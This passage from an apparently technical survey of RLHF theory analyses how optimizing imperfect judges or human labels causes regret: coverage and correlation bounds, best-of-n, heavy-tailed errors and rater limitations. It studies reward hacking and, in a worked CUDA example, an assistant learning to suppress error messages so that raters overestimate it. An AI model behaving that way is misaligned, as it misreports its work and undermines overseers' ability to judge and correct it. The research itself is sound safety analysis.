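The same identity holds with the human-judgment reward $h$ in place of $u$. The transfer term from $g$ to $u$ is the sum of the terms from $g$ to $h$ and from $h$ to $u$, so each of these two terms can add to the shortfall or offset the other.

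If $u-g$ depends only on the prompt, the transfer term is zero, because both policies are evaluated on the same prompts. A judge can therefore overscore all responses to easy questions by the same large amount without causing any regret. The term is negative when $g$ underrates the trained policy's responses more than the comparison policy's.

A difference in scale does not cancel. If $g = 2u$, the two rewards have the same best policies, but every regret under $g$ is twice the regret under $u$, and the transfer term accounts for the difference. For plain expected reward, we can multiply $g$ by any positive constant $a$, which multiplies the regret under $g$ by $a$ and changes the errors to $u - ag$. Bradley-Terry labels fix the unit of $g$, since a lead of one point means winning 73% of comparisons. Nothing comparable fixes the unit of $u$, so stating a bound on regret under $u$ requires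 choosing one.

### Bounding the term by the largest error

The simplest bound says the transfer term is at most the average spread of the errors, where the spread for a prompt is the largest value of $u-g$ over all responses minus the smallest. If $u$ and $g$ never differ by more than 0.05, the transfer term is at most 0.1. The bound is smaller when the policies overlap. If they share 70% of their probability, the transfer term is at most 30% of the largest spread.

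In the consultation example, $u-g$ ranges from −0.6 for the fluent summary with the drug error to 0.2 for the short one. The bound is 0.8, twice the actual transfer term, because the range includes the fluent summary, which the trained policy never produces.

This bound needs no assumption about the policies, but it requires $g$ to be accurate on every possible response, including ones no policy has yet produced. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that this condition fails in many realistic cases of reward hacking, where the training reward can be arbitrarily far from the true one in some situations. One of their examples simulates traffic in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, which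 keeps the motorway fast and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

### Bounding the term by coverage

Large errors on responses that the trained policy rarely gives do little harm. A bound that accounts for this depends on how well $g$ agrees with $u$ on the starting policy's responses and how far the other policies move from the starting policy.

For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, let

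$$D(x,a,b) = \big[u(x,a)-u(x,b)\big] - \big[g(x,a)-g(x,b)\big]$$

be the disagreement about how much better $a$ is than $b$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square of $D$ when both responses come from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Anything that depends only on the prompt drops out of $D$.

Now let $a$ come from another policy $\pi$, while $b$ still comes from $\pi_0$. The average of $D$ is then the same as an average over pairs from $\pi_0$ in which each pair has the weight $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares:

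$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[u-g]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[u-g]\Big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\varepsilon = \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon.$$

The last step holds because the average squared ratio under $\pi_0$ equals the average ratio under $\pi$, which is the coverage coefficient. Applying the inequality to both policies gives

$$\text{transfer term} \le \big(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\big)\,\varepsilon.$$

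Huang and colleagues apply the same inequality to the errors of the learned reward, and their χ² penalty then removes the trained policy's coefficient from the bound. A χ² penalty can also remove that coefficient here, but more labels from $g$ would not reduce $\varepsilon$.

### The calculation for best-of-$n$ sampling

The coverage coefficient of best-of-$n$ sampling is easy to calculate. Rank each response by the share $t$ of the starting policy's responses that score lower. Without ties, $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the best of $n$ draws has density $n\,t^{n-1}$. This density is also the probability ratio, so

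$$C = \int_0^1 \big(n\,t^{n-1}\big)^2\,dt = \frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

which is close to $n/2$ when $n$ is large. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the equivalent formula for the χ² divergence, $C-1 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, as an upper bound.

Ties and short answers make the true value of $C$ smaller. If the starting policy gives the best response half the time, $C$ cannot exceed 2 for any $n$. The true KL divergence is also smaller than the value given by the usual formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Many researchers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound.

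Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the comparison policy spreads its probability over a quarter of the starting policy's responses, so its coefficient is 4. The regret of best-of-$n$ under $g$ against this policy is at most $0.75^n$, the chance that none of the $n$ draws lands in the judge's top quarter.

| $n$ | Coverage coefficient | Regret under $g$, at most | Transfer term, at most | Regret under $u$, at most |
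|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 32.3 | under 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 256 | 128.2 | under 0.001 | 1.33 | 1 (no information) |

Increasing the number of draws from $n=12$ to $n=64$ removes almost all the remaining regret under $g$ but weakens the guarantee under $u$. Once $n$ reaches 128, the transfer bound exceeds 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

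These bounds are somewhat loose. The term depends only on how each policy differs from $\pi_0$, so we can replace each $\sqrt{C}$ with $\sqrt{(C-1)/2}$. This lowers the transfer bound from 0.35 to 0.20 at $n=4$ and from 0.77 to 0.52 at $n=64$, but the bound still grows roughly as $\sqrt n$.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in the worst case, no method that can sample from the starting policy and look up an imperfect reward can avoid the loss altogether. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imperfect reward's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. For every coverage level $C^*$ from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a pair of true and imperfect rewards for which the method has regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$ against a policy with coverage coefficient at most $C^*$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C^*=64$, this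 lower bound is 0.2. More computation does not help, because the method lacks information about the true reward.

They also show that best-of-$n$ does worse than necessary when $n$ is large, and propose a sampling method with a χ² penalty whose guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using a general-purpose reward model to choose among answers. Here the true reward is whether the answer is correct, so no second model is needed to represent it. With best-of-$n$, accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, although the reward model's score kept rising. With the new method, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

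### Bounding the term by correlation

The coverage bound needs $u$ and $g$ on a common scale. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by measuring agreement with a correlation. They call $g$ a correlated proxy for $u$ if the two rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. For a language model that answers single prompts, their theorem becomes

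$$\frac{J_u(\hat\pi)-J_u(\pi_0)}{\sigma_u} \ge \frac1\rho\left(\frac{J_g(\hat\pi)-J_g(\pi_0)}{\sigma_g}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,(C^{\hat\pi}-1)}\right).$$

Here $J$ leaves out the KL penalty, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the rewards under the starting policy. The theorem covers any policy that gives only responses the starting policy can give.

To prove the theorem, we shift and rescale $g$ and $u$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 under $\pi_0$, and call the results $\tilde g$ and $\tilde u$. Then $\tilde g - \rho \tilde u$ has variance $1-\rho^2$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move when the policy changes. Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

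The comparison policy here is the starting policy, so the result concerns whether training helps at all. Training has improved $u$ if the right-hand side is positive, but if it is negative, the theorem only limits how far $u$ can have fallen. In the consultation example, with all four summaries equally likely at the start, the correlation between $u$ and $g$ is 0.57. Under the bound, the policy that always pads could lose up to 0.29 in utility, but it actually gains 0.225 because two of the four summaries are much worse than the padded one.

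The correlation required rises quickly with the amount of optimization. Suppose $g$ is normally distributed under the starting policy and we use best-of-$n$ sampling on $g$. The theorem guarantees an improvement in $u$ at $n=4$ if the correlation is above 0.42, at $n=16$ if it is above 0.76, and at $n=64$ if it is above 0.91. These are worst-case requirements; if $u$ and $g$ are jointly normal, any positive correlation is enough, and the gain in $u$ keeps growing with $n$.

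A high correlation can also be misleading when it is calculated across many prompts. Suppose differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance of each reward, and the prompt averages of $u$ and $g$ are perfectly correlated. If the two rewards are unrelated among responses to the same prompt, the overall correlation is still 0.8, but a policy gains nothing by choosing responses with higher $g$. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before calculating the correlation avoids this problem. The theorem still holds because the subtraction doesn't change the differences in expected reward between policies.

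Laidlaw and colleagues are clear that the theorem does not promise an improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy improves on the starting policy under both rewards, but the right-hand side is never positive for any policy. Using the theorem as a check also requires knowing $\rho$, which takes some measurement of $u$. (Estimating such quantities from human labels is a separate problem, and a later section covers it.)

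The theorem suggests penalizing the square root of the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by training on a small reward model and using a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 under the larger model. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs. The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27.

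The experiment omits one obvious comparison, a policy trained directly on the larger model, because with enough optimization such a policy could exploit that model too. The experiment therefore shows only that a penalty helps a policy's improvement under one reward model carry over to another.

Over many steps, an agent can stay close to the starting policy in each action and still end up in very different situations. In a simulated insulin controller, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the divergence to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, this is the same as applying it to actions alone.

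### A rare response that the judge overrates

An example shows that ordinary agreement guarantees little. Suppose there is one prompt, and the starting policy gives a certain bad response with probability 0.001. The judge scores this response 1, but its utility is 0. Both rewards give every other response 0.5.

In 99.8% of random pairs of responses from the starting policy, neither response is the bad one, and $u$ and $g$ agree exactly. The bad response appears in an average of two out of every 1,000 such pairs, so a test of that size has about a 13.5% chance of missing it altogether.

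Without a penalty, the best policy under $g$ always gives the bad response. This policy has zero regret under $g$ but a regret of 0.5 under $u$, the largest possible in this example.

Whether a KL penalty prevents this depends on its weight $\beta$. The limit policy gives the bad response a probability proportional to $0.001\,e^{1/\beta}$ and all the others together a probability proportional to $0.999\,e^{0.5/\beta}$. The table compares the KL penalty with χPO's combined χ² and KL penalty at the same weight.

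| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of the bad response, KL only | Loss of utility, KL only | Share of the bad response, χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.006 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.9% |
| none | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |

Lowering the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a moderate problem into an almost complete failure. The χ² term prevents this, but it doesn't depend on $u$, so it would hold back a rare response just as strongly if people loved it.

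The sharper version of the coverage bound is tight in this example. It limits the transfer term to 1.0 for the policy that always gives the bad response, which has a coverage coefficient of 1,000. When that policy is compared with one that never gives the bad response, the actual transfer term is also 1, because the regret is −0.5 under $g$ and 0.5 under $u$.

The correlation between $u$ and $g$ is −1, because the bad response scores highest under $g$ and lowest under $u$, and each reward gives all the other responses the same score. Laidlaw and colleagues would therefore not count this $g$ as a proxy. But the correlation rises to 0.988 if the other responses' scores vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, all stay below 1, and are still the same under $u$ and $g$. The bad response still has the highest score under $g$, and a policy that always gives it still loses about 0.5 in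 utility compared with the starting policy.

### Low average error with high regret

Lukas (2025), in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, summarizes a paper that studies how typical this example is. In that paper, an error-regret mismatch is the combination of an accurate reward model and a high-regret policy.

They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with error within a fixed limit leads to a policy with regret within a second fixed limit. The error is averaged over the data distribution and measured as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. In the example above, the average error of $g$ is 0.2% of the range of $u$, but the resulting policy has a regret of 1.

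They also prove that if the data distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. With a penalty for leaving the starting policy, a small enough error guarantees that training improves on that policy, unless it is already optimal under the penalized true reward. But the error may have to be extremely small. Without a penalty, the sufficient error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and this result is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the rarest responses are far less likely.

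For a fixed error, the results are negative. A data distribution is unsafe if some high-regret policy gives only responses whose total probability in the data is below the allowed error, because a reward model can rate those responses highest and be exactly right everywhere else. In an example from Lukas, a chatbot's reward model learns to penalize harmful answers, but its training data contains almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. The model can rate answers in that style highly without a noticeable rise in its average error.

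No data distribution is safe if there are enough harmful styles that have no responses in common. With 100 such styles and an allowed error of 1%, at least one style makes up 1% or less of the data. Collecting more examples of one style reduces the share of the data left for the others.

The paper extends the negative result to RLHF with Bradley-Terry labels and a KL penalty. It assumes that the starting policy gives every response some probability, and that every prompt has at least one response with low true reward and a sufficiently small starting probability. Under these assumptions, the data distribution is unsafe whichever prompts the developer chooses.

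As a response becomes rarer under the starting policy, its contribution to the average error shrinks faster than the KL penalty for favoring it grows. For a response with starting probability $p$ to take half of the trained policy's probability, its learned reward must exceed that of the others by about $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $p=10^{-6}$, the gap is about 1.4. If the response's true reward is 0.5 below the others, it is overrated by 1.9, but this adds only about two millionths to the average error.

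These are worst-case results, so a data distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model within the allowed error is bad, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many failures in practice come from such reward models. For an existing judge, the question is whether that judge overrates rare bad responses. We can't tell this from its average agreement with people, but a search for responses it scores too highly can find such errors.

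### When a KL penalty limits the damage

In the last calculation, the rare response had to score 1.4 above the others, which is impossible if the judge's scores are confined to between 0 and 1. If a one-in-a-million bad response scores 1 and the others score 0.5, it makes up only about 0.015% of the trained policy's output at $\beta=0.1$. Limiting the score therefore helps against isolated errors, but it helps less when many bad responses share a flaw that the judge rewards, because their probabilities add up.

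Most reward models have no such limit on their scores. For these, the protection depends on how often extreme errors occur. Suppose that $u-g$ has sub-Gaussian tails under the starting policy, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with some standard deviation $s$. Mroueh's bound on reward improvement, applied to the error instead of the reward, then gives

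$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[u-g]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[u-g]\Big| \le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

If the errors are normal and the same size as in the best-of-$n$ table, the transfer term is at most 0.20 at $n=4$ and 0.30 at $n=64$, compared with coverage bounds of 0.35 and 0.77. The KL-based bound grows very slowly because the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ grows only as $\log n$.

Estimating $s$ is difficult because it depends on the worst errors, which a sample may not contain. In the example with the overrated response, the standard deviation of $u-g$ is 0.03, but the smallest $s$ that satisfies the condition is 0.27. Using the standard deviation to estimate $s$ would understate the possible loss by a factor of about eight.

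If the tails are heavier still, limiting the KL divergence gives no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the training reward as true utility plus error, and call it heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. They prove that with such a reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high training reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If utility itself is not heavy-tailed, these policies have hardly more true utility than the starting policy, because the divergence is so small. The result needs no assumption about how error and utility are related.

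The proof moves a little probability to extreme outcomes. Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a policy increases this probability to $1/t$. The average reward then rises by about 1.5 for any large $t$. The KL divergence is about 0.013 at $t=1{,}000$ and less than 0.00003 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, increasing it to $1/t$ raises the average reward by about 1, but the KL divergence stays near 1.

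Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If error and utility are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty gets lighter. They find a similar contrast for a method that uses no KL penalty and keeps only responses whose training reward is above a high threshold. If error is independent of utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, average utility falls back to that of the starting policy as the threshold rises.

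The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together. They also note that this failure can't happen when the reward is bounded. But a bounded error can still cause a large loss at a given penalty weight, as in the example of the overrated response, where scores stay between 0 and 1.

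A 2024 paper tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. The paper also reports a direct search for token sequences that the larger model scores highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests that the models' errors were not heavy-tailed, although the tests measured the reward and not the error, and covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

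If errors are usually light-tailed, the fall in the gold score in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of utility. Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of utility. They give an example in which only mediocre responses have noisy scores. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses, and utility stays bounded however strongly one selects for the score. Independence is also unlikely for a judge that favours long answers, because it overrates padded answers the most, and padding makes answers less useful.

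## Why human labels may not reveal what people want

Suppose a developer replaces the judge with people who label every pair. If their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some human-judgment reward $h$, the regret theorems apply with $h$ in place of $r^*$. With enough labels, the trained policy then has low regret under $h$, and there is no substitution gap.

Low regret under $h$ implies low regret under the intended utility $u$ if $u-h$ is the same for every response to a prompt. This requires that raters know everything that affects how good a response is, that they want the same things, and that their choices depend only on how much better one response is than the other. If one of these conditions fails, more labels don't bring $h$ closer to $u$.

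### Two utilities with the same labels

In some cases no algorithm could recover $u$ from the labels. Suppose that two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, would lead raters to give exactly the same distribution of labels on every pair the learner could ask about. The learner then produces the same policy, or the same random mix of policies, whichever utility is the real one. Write $\mathrm{Reg}_1$ and $\mathrm{Reg}_2$ for regret under the two utilities, and define their separation as

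$$\Delta = \min_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_1(\pi)+\mathrm{Reg}_2(\pi)\big].$$

The two expected regrets of any learner add up to at least $\Delta$, so the larger one is at least half of that:

$$\max\big\{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_1(\hat\pi)],\; \mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_2(\hat\pi)]\big\} \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

For example, suppose response $A$ is better than $B$ by 0.4 under $u_1$ and worse by 0.4 under $u_2$. A policy that gives $A$ with probability $p$ has a regret of $0.4(1-p)$ under $u_1$ and $0.4p$ under $u_2$. These regrets add up to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. Choosing between the responses with a fair coin gives a regret of 0.2 under both.

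The argument requires the labels to have the same distribution under both utilities on every pair the learner can ask about, because enough labels would eventually reveal even a slight difference. The learner must also have no other information that could tell the two utilities apart, such as an automatic test of correctness or background knowledge that rules out $u_2$. If one policy is best under both utilities, $\Delta$ is zero and the ambiguity does no harm. Finally, this is a worst-case bound, so regret is high under at least one of the two utilities, but that may not be the real one.

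Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, compares two worlds that differ only on a share $\alpha$ of prompts. On these prompts, raters favour the better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. If using the wrong world's policy costs $\gamma$ on average, the theorem says that after $n$ labels the worst-case regret is at least

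$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound falls from $0.17\gamma$ at 100 labels to $0.004\gamma$ at 1,000. But when there are two actions and the worlds disagree about which is better, the labelling rule implies a stronger bound that does not shrink with more labels. Suppose a rater picks the better action 60% of the time when it is $A$ and 40% of the time when it is $B$. The rater then picks $A$ 60% of the time in both worlds, so the learner gets the same distribution of labels in each, and half the separation remains as regret. Gaikwad proposes finding out which prompts are affected, but that would not be enough here, because the learner would also need to be told whether the labels favour the better or the worse action.

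### Errors that raters cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an agent did. The rater forms a belief about what happened and gives Bradley-Terry labels based on the expected reward under that belief. If the same events always look the same to raters, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons finds the policy that looks best to them on average. Here $h$ is the utility raters expect given what they see.

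In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

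| What happened | What the log shows | $u$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | drivers | −5 | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it with errors shown is worth 3.5 points on average under both $u$ and $h$. Suppressing errors lowers the average to 3.0 under $u$ but raises it to 4.5 under $h$, so RLHF trains the assistant to suppress them. This policy has zero regret under $h$ and 0.5 under $u$.

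Suppressing errors can improve the assistant's rating even when the rater is suspicious. It does so as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6, because a visible failure looks even worse. More suspicion can also lead RLHF to choose a worse action. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the rater estimates its value at −4.4. RLHF then picks attempting the installation with errors shown, which is worth −2.5, because the rater can see that nothing is hidden.

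Lang and colleagues call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation, because the policy gains approval by making raters overestimate it. They call the other overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that a policy that looks best to raters but isn't optimal shows at least one of these failures when compared with any optimal policy that doesn't look best.

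Knowing exactly what raters believe can help the learner, but in the CUDA example there are two utilities that even this learner cannot distinguish. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels depend only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Suppose again that the rater thinks they are equally likely. The labels are then the same if success is worth 10 points in both cases, or if it is worth 9 with errors shown and 11 with errors suppressed. With a 50% success rate, showing errors is better by 0.5 under the first utility and worse by 0.5 under the second, so any algorithm has a regret of at least 0.25 under one of them. The second utility is odd, and a developer could reasonably assume it away, but the labels are equally consistent with both.

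Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a learner that knew the rater's beliefs in four small simulated settings. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the learner that knew the beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels left the reward ambiguous there too. When the labels do determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But specifying each rater's beliefs would be very hard for complex tasks.

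Evidence suggests that this also happens with real raters and language models. Lang and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), in which RLHF raised evaluators' approval without a matching gain in correctness. They connect such results to both partial observation and evaluators' limited time. The two are closely related, since a step that a rater has no time to check is effectively hidden from them. A rater short of time could likewise approve the fluent consultation summary without noticing its drug error.

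### Raters who want different things

The theorems also assume that all labels come from one reward function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is information that influences the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 0.1 utility by seeing it, while the others gain 0.9. Showing it to everyone raises average utility by 0.10. But if users always choose what they prefer, 80% of the labels are against showing it, and RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

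If the low-income students gained only 0.1, the labels would be identical, but showing the information would lower average utility by 0.06. By the two-world argument, any method that sees only these labels has regret of at least 0.03 in one of the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version. For any deterministic algorithm, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, there are populations for which the learned reward ranks responses differently than average utility does.

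They also show that if the compared pairs are drawn uniformly at random, standard reward fitting learns a reward that ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 paper on collective decisions in machine learning, points out that RLHF therefore has the same faults as this rule. For example, it can pass over a response that beats every other one in direct comparisons, and raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

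Under a mild condition, the ranking does match average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. Ordinary noise may roughly fit this description, but opinions about the Pell Grant do not, because they vary with income far more than opinions about most other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem in real human labels. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't indicate which criterion they used. The researchers trained reward models on each part of the dataset and on the whole, then tested them on pairs containing one safe response and one harmful response that a "jailbreak" prompt had made a chatbot produce.

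| Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Picks the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method learns a range of possible scores for each response and uses a value near the bottom. It avoids many responses that score well on one criterion and badly on the other, without being told that there are two criteria. The table measures the choices of reward models, not the behaviour of policies trained on them.

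### How much average utility can be lost

In the Pell Grant example, users always choose what they prefer, so the labels don't show how strongly they feel. Bradley-Terry labels carry some of this information, because a user who cares more chooses more consistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that this information still isn't enough to find the best policy on average.

Let $b$ be the weight of utility differences in each user's labels (the paper writes it as $\beta$), and suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each user labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

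$$D(b) = \frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible responses. The equilibrium policies discussed earlier achieve exactly this value, so their guarantee cannot be improved.

The proof constructs a population whose labels are all coin tosses, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. With $b = 5$, a user prefers a response of utility 1 to one of utility 0 more than 99% of the time. In this population, 19.9% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The remaining 80.1% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from any other. The minority's strong preferences for the special response balance the majority's weak preferences against it.

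The special response has an average utility of 0.199, while each of the others has 0.080. With 100 responses, the labels would look the same whichever one was special, so no method can do better across these possibilities than choosing at random. Random choice gives an average utility of 0.081, which is less than half of what was achievable, and labels from more users wouldn't help.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum, as the bounds show:

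| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per user | at least $D(b)$; 2.5 at $b=5$ | at least $D(b)$ |
| Equilibrium policy | $D(b)$ | $D(b)$ |
| RLHF | above $D(b)$, at most $D(b)^2$; 6.4 at $b=5$ | can grow exponentially with $b$ |

The exponential case has three responses. Nearly all labelled comparisons involve a popular response $c$, but the starting policy almost never produces it, so the KL limit prevents the trained policy from producing it often. The policy has to choose between $a$, which most users like a little, and $b$, which a tiny minority loves. Against $c$, the minority's votes give $b$ a slightly higher win rate than $a$. The fitted reward therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, although $b$ has far lower average utility.

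This example needs labelled pairs that are quite different from the starting policy's responses. When the pairs are drawn from the starting policy, as in the χPO theorem, *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how badly RLHF can do, and the only known lower bound is the one without a KL limit.

### Labels that look beyond the response

Even a fully informed rater with typical preferences may judge something other than the reward of what they are shown. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider raters who compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that raters add up the reward in each stretch, but raters may instead judge how far each stretch departs from the best possible behaviour, which the paper calls the stretch's regret.

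Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. It loses 2 points on any two-step segment, but one segment follows the shortest route while another strays from it and has a regret of 4. The usual model predicts that raters are indifferent between the two, while the regret model predicts that they prefer the direct route 98% of the time. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better.

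If raters follow the regret model but the algorithm assumes the usual one, the algorithm learns how much each action falls short of the best action and treats this shortfall as the reward. With unlimited data and an exact fit, the same policies remain optimal, so the mistake does no harm. With estimation errors, the learned reward can push the agent towards ending a task too early or avoiding its end. Knox and colleagues still found decent performance under certain conditions.

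The two models make the same predictions for complete answers to a single prompt if nothing random happens along the way. This problem therefore matters less for the one-response setting of most regret theorems than for long conversations, agents and unfinished reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by where they expect it to lead. Their training method is based on this assumption, and they report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks. These gains support the method but are only indirect evidence about how raters think.

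If raters look ahead, their labels also depend on how capable they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that leads to a further choice, where the agent can win or lose 10 points. A rater who expects the agent to win 90% of the time will value the risky action at 8 points and usually prefer it. But if the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, the risky action loses 2 points on average.

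More labels on the same choice cannot reveal the mistake. A rater who expects the agent to win half the time, but values a win at 26 points, would also value the risky action at 8 points and give the same labels. If the agent actually wins 40% of the time, the risky action is then worth 4.4 points. Playing safe is the best policy in one case and taking the risk is best in the other, so any method that uses only these labels has a regret of at least 1 in one of them. The learner could avoid this by also asking raters to compare a win directly with the safe outcome.

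Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a rater's belief about the long-run value of one action is off by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. Here $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.5 can reduce expected return by up to 5 points. The theorem assumes noiseless labels and a policy that is consistent with all of them. In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues found that telling raters different things about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

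### Better-informed raters

Developers can respond by informing raters better or learning more about them. By the two-world argument, this works if utilities that would otherwise produce the same labels then produce different ones.

The most direct remedy for hidden errors is to show raters more. If the CUDA log recorded every suppressed message, $h$ would equal $u$ in that example. Full inspection takes a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully informed judgments with many that take less effort. They also suggest letting raters question the model about what it did. This requires getting truthful answers from the model, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

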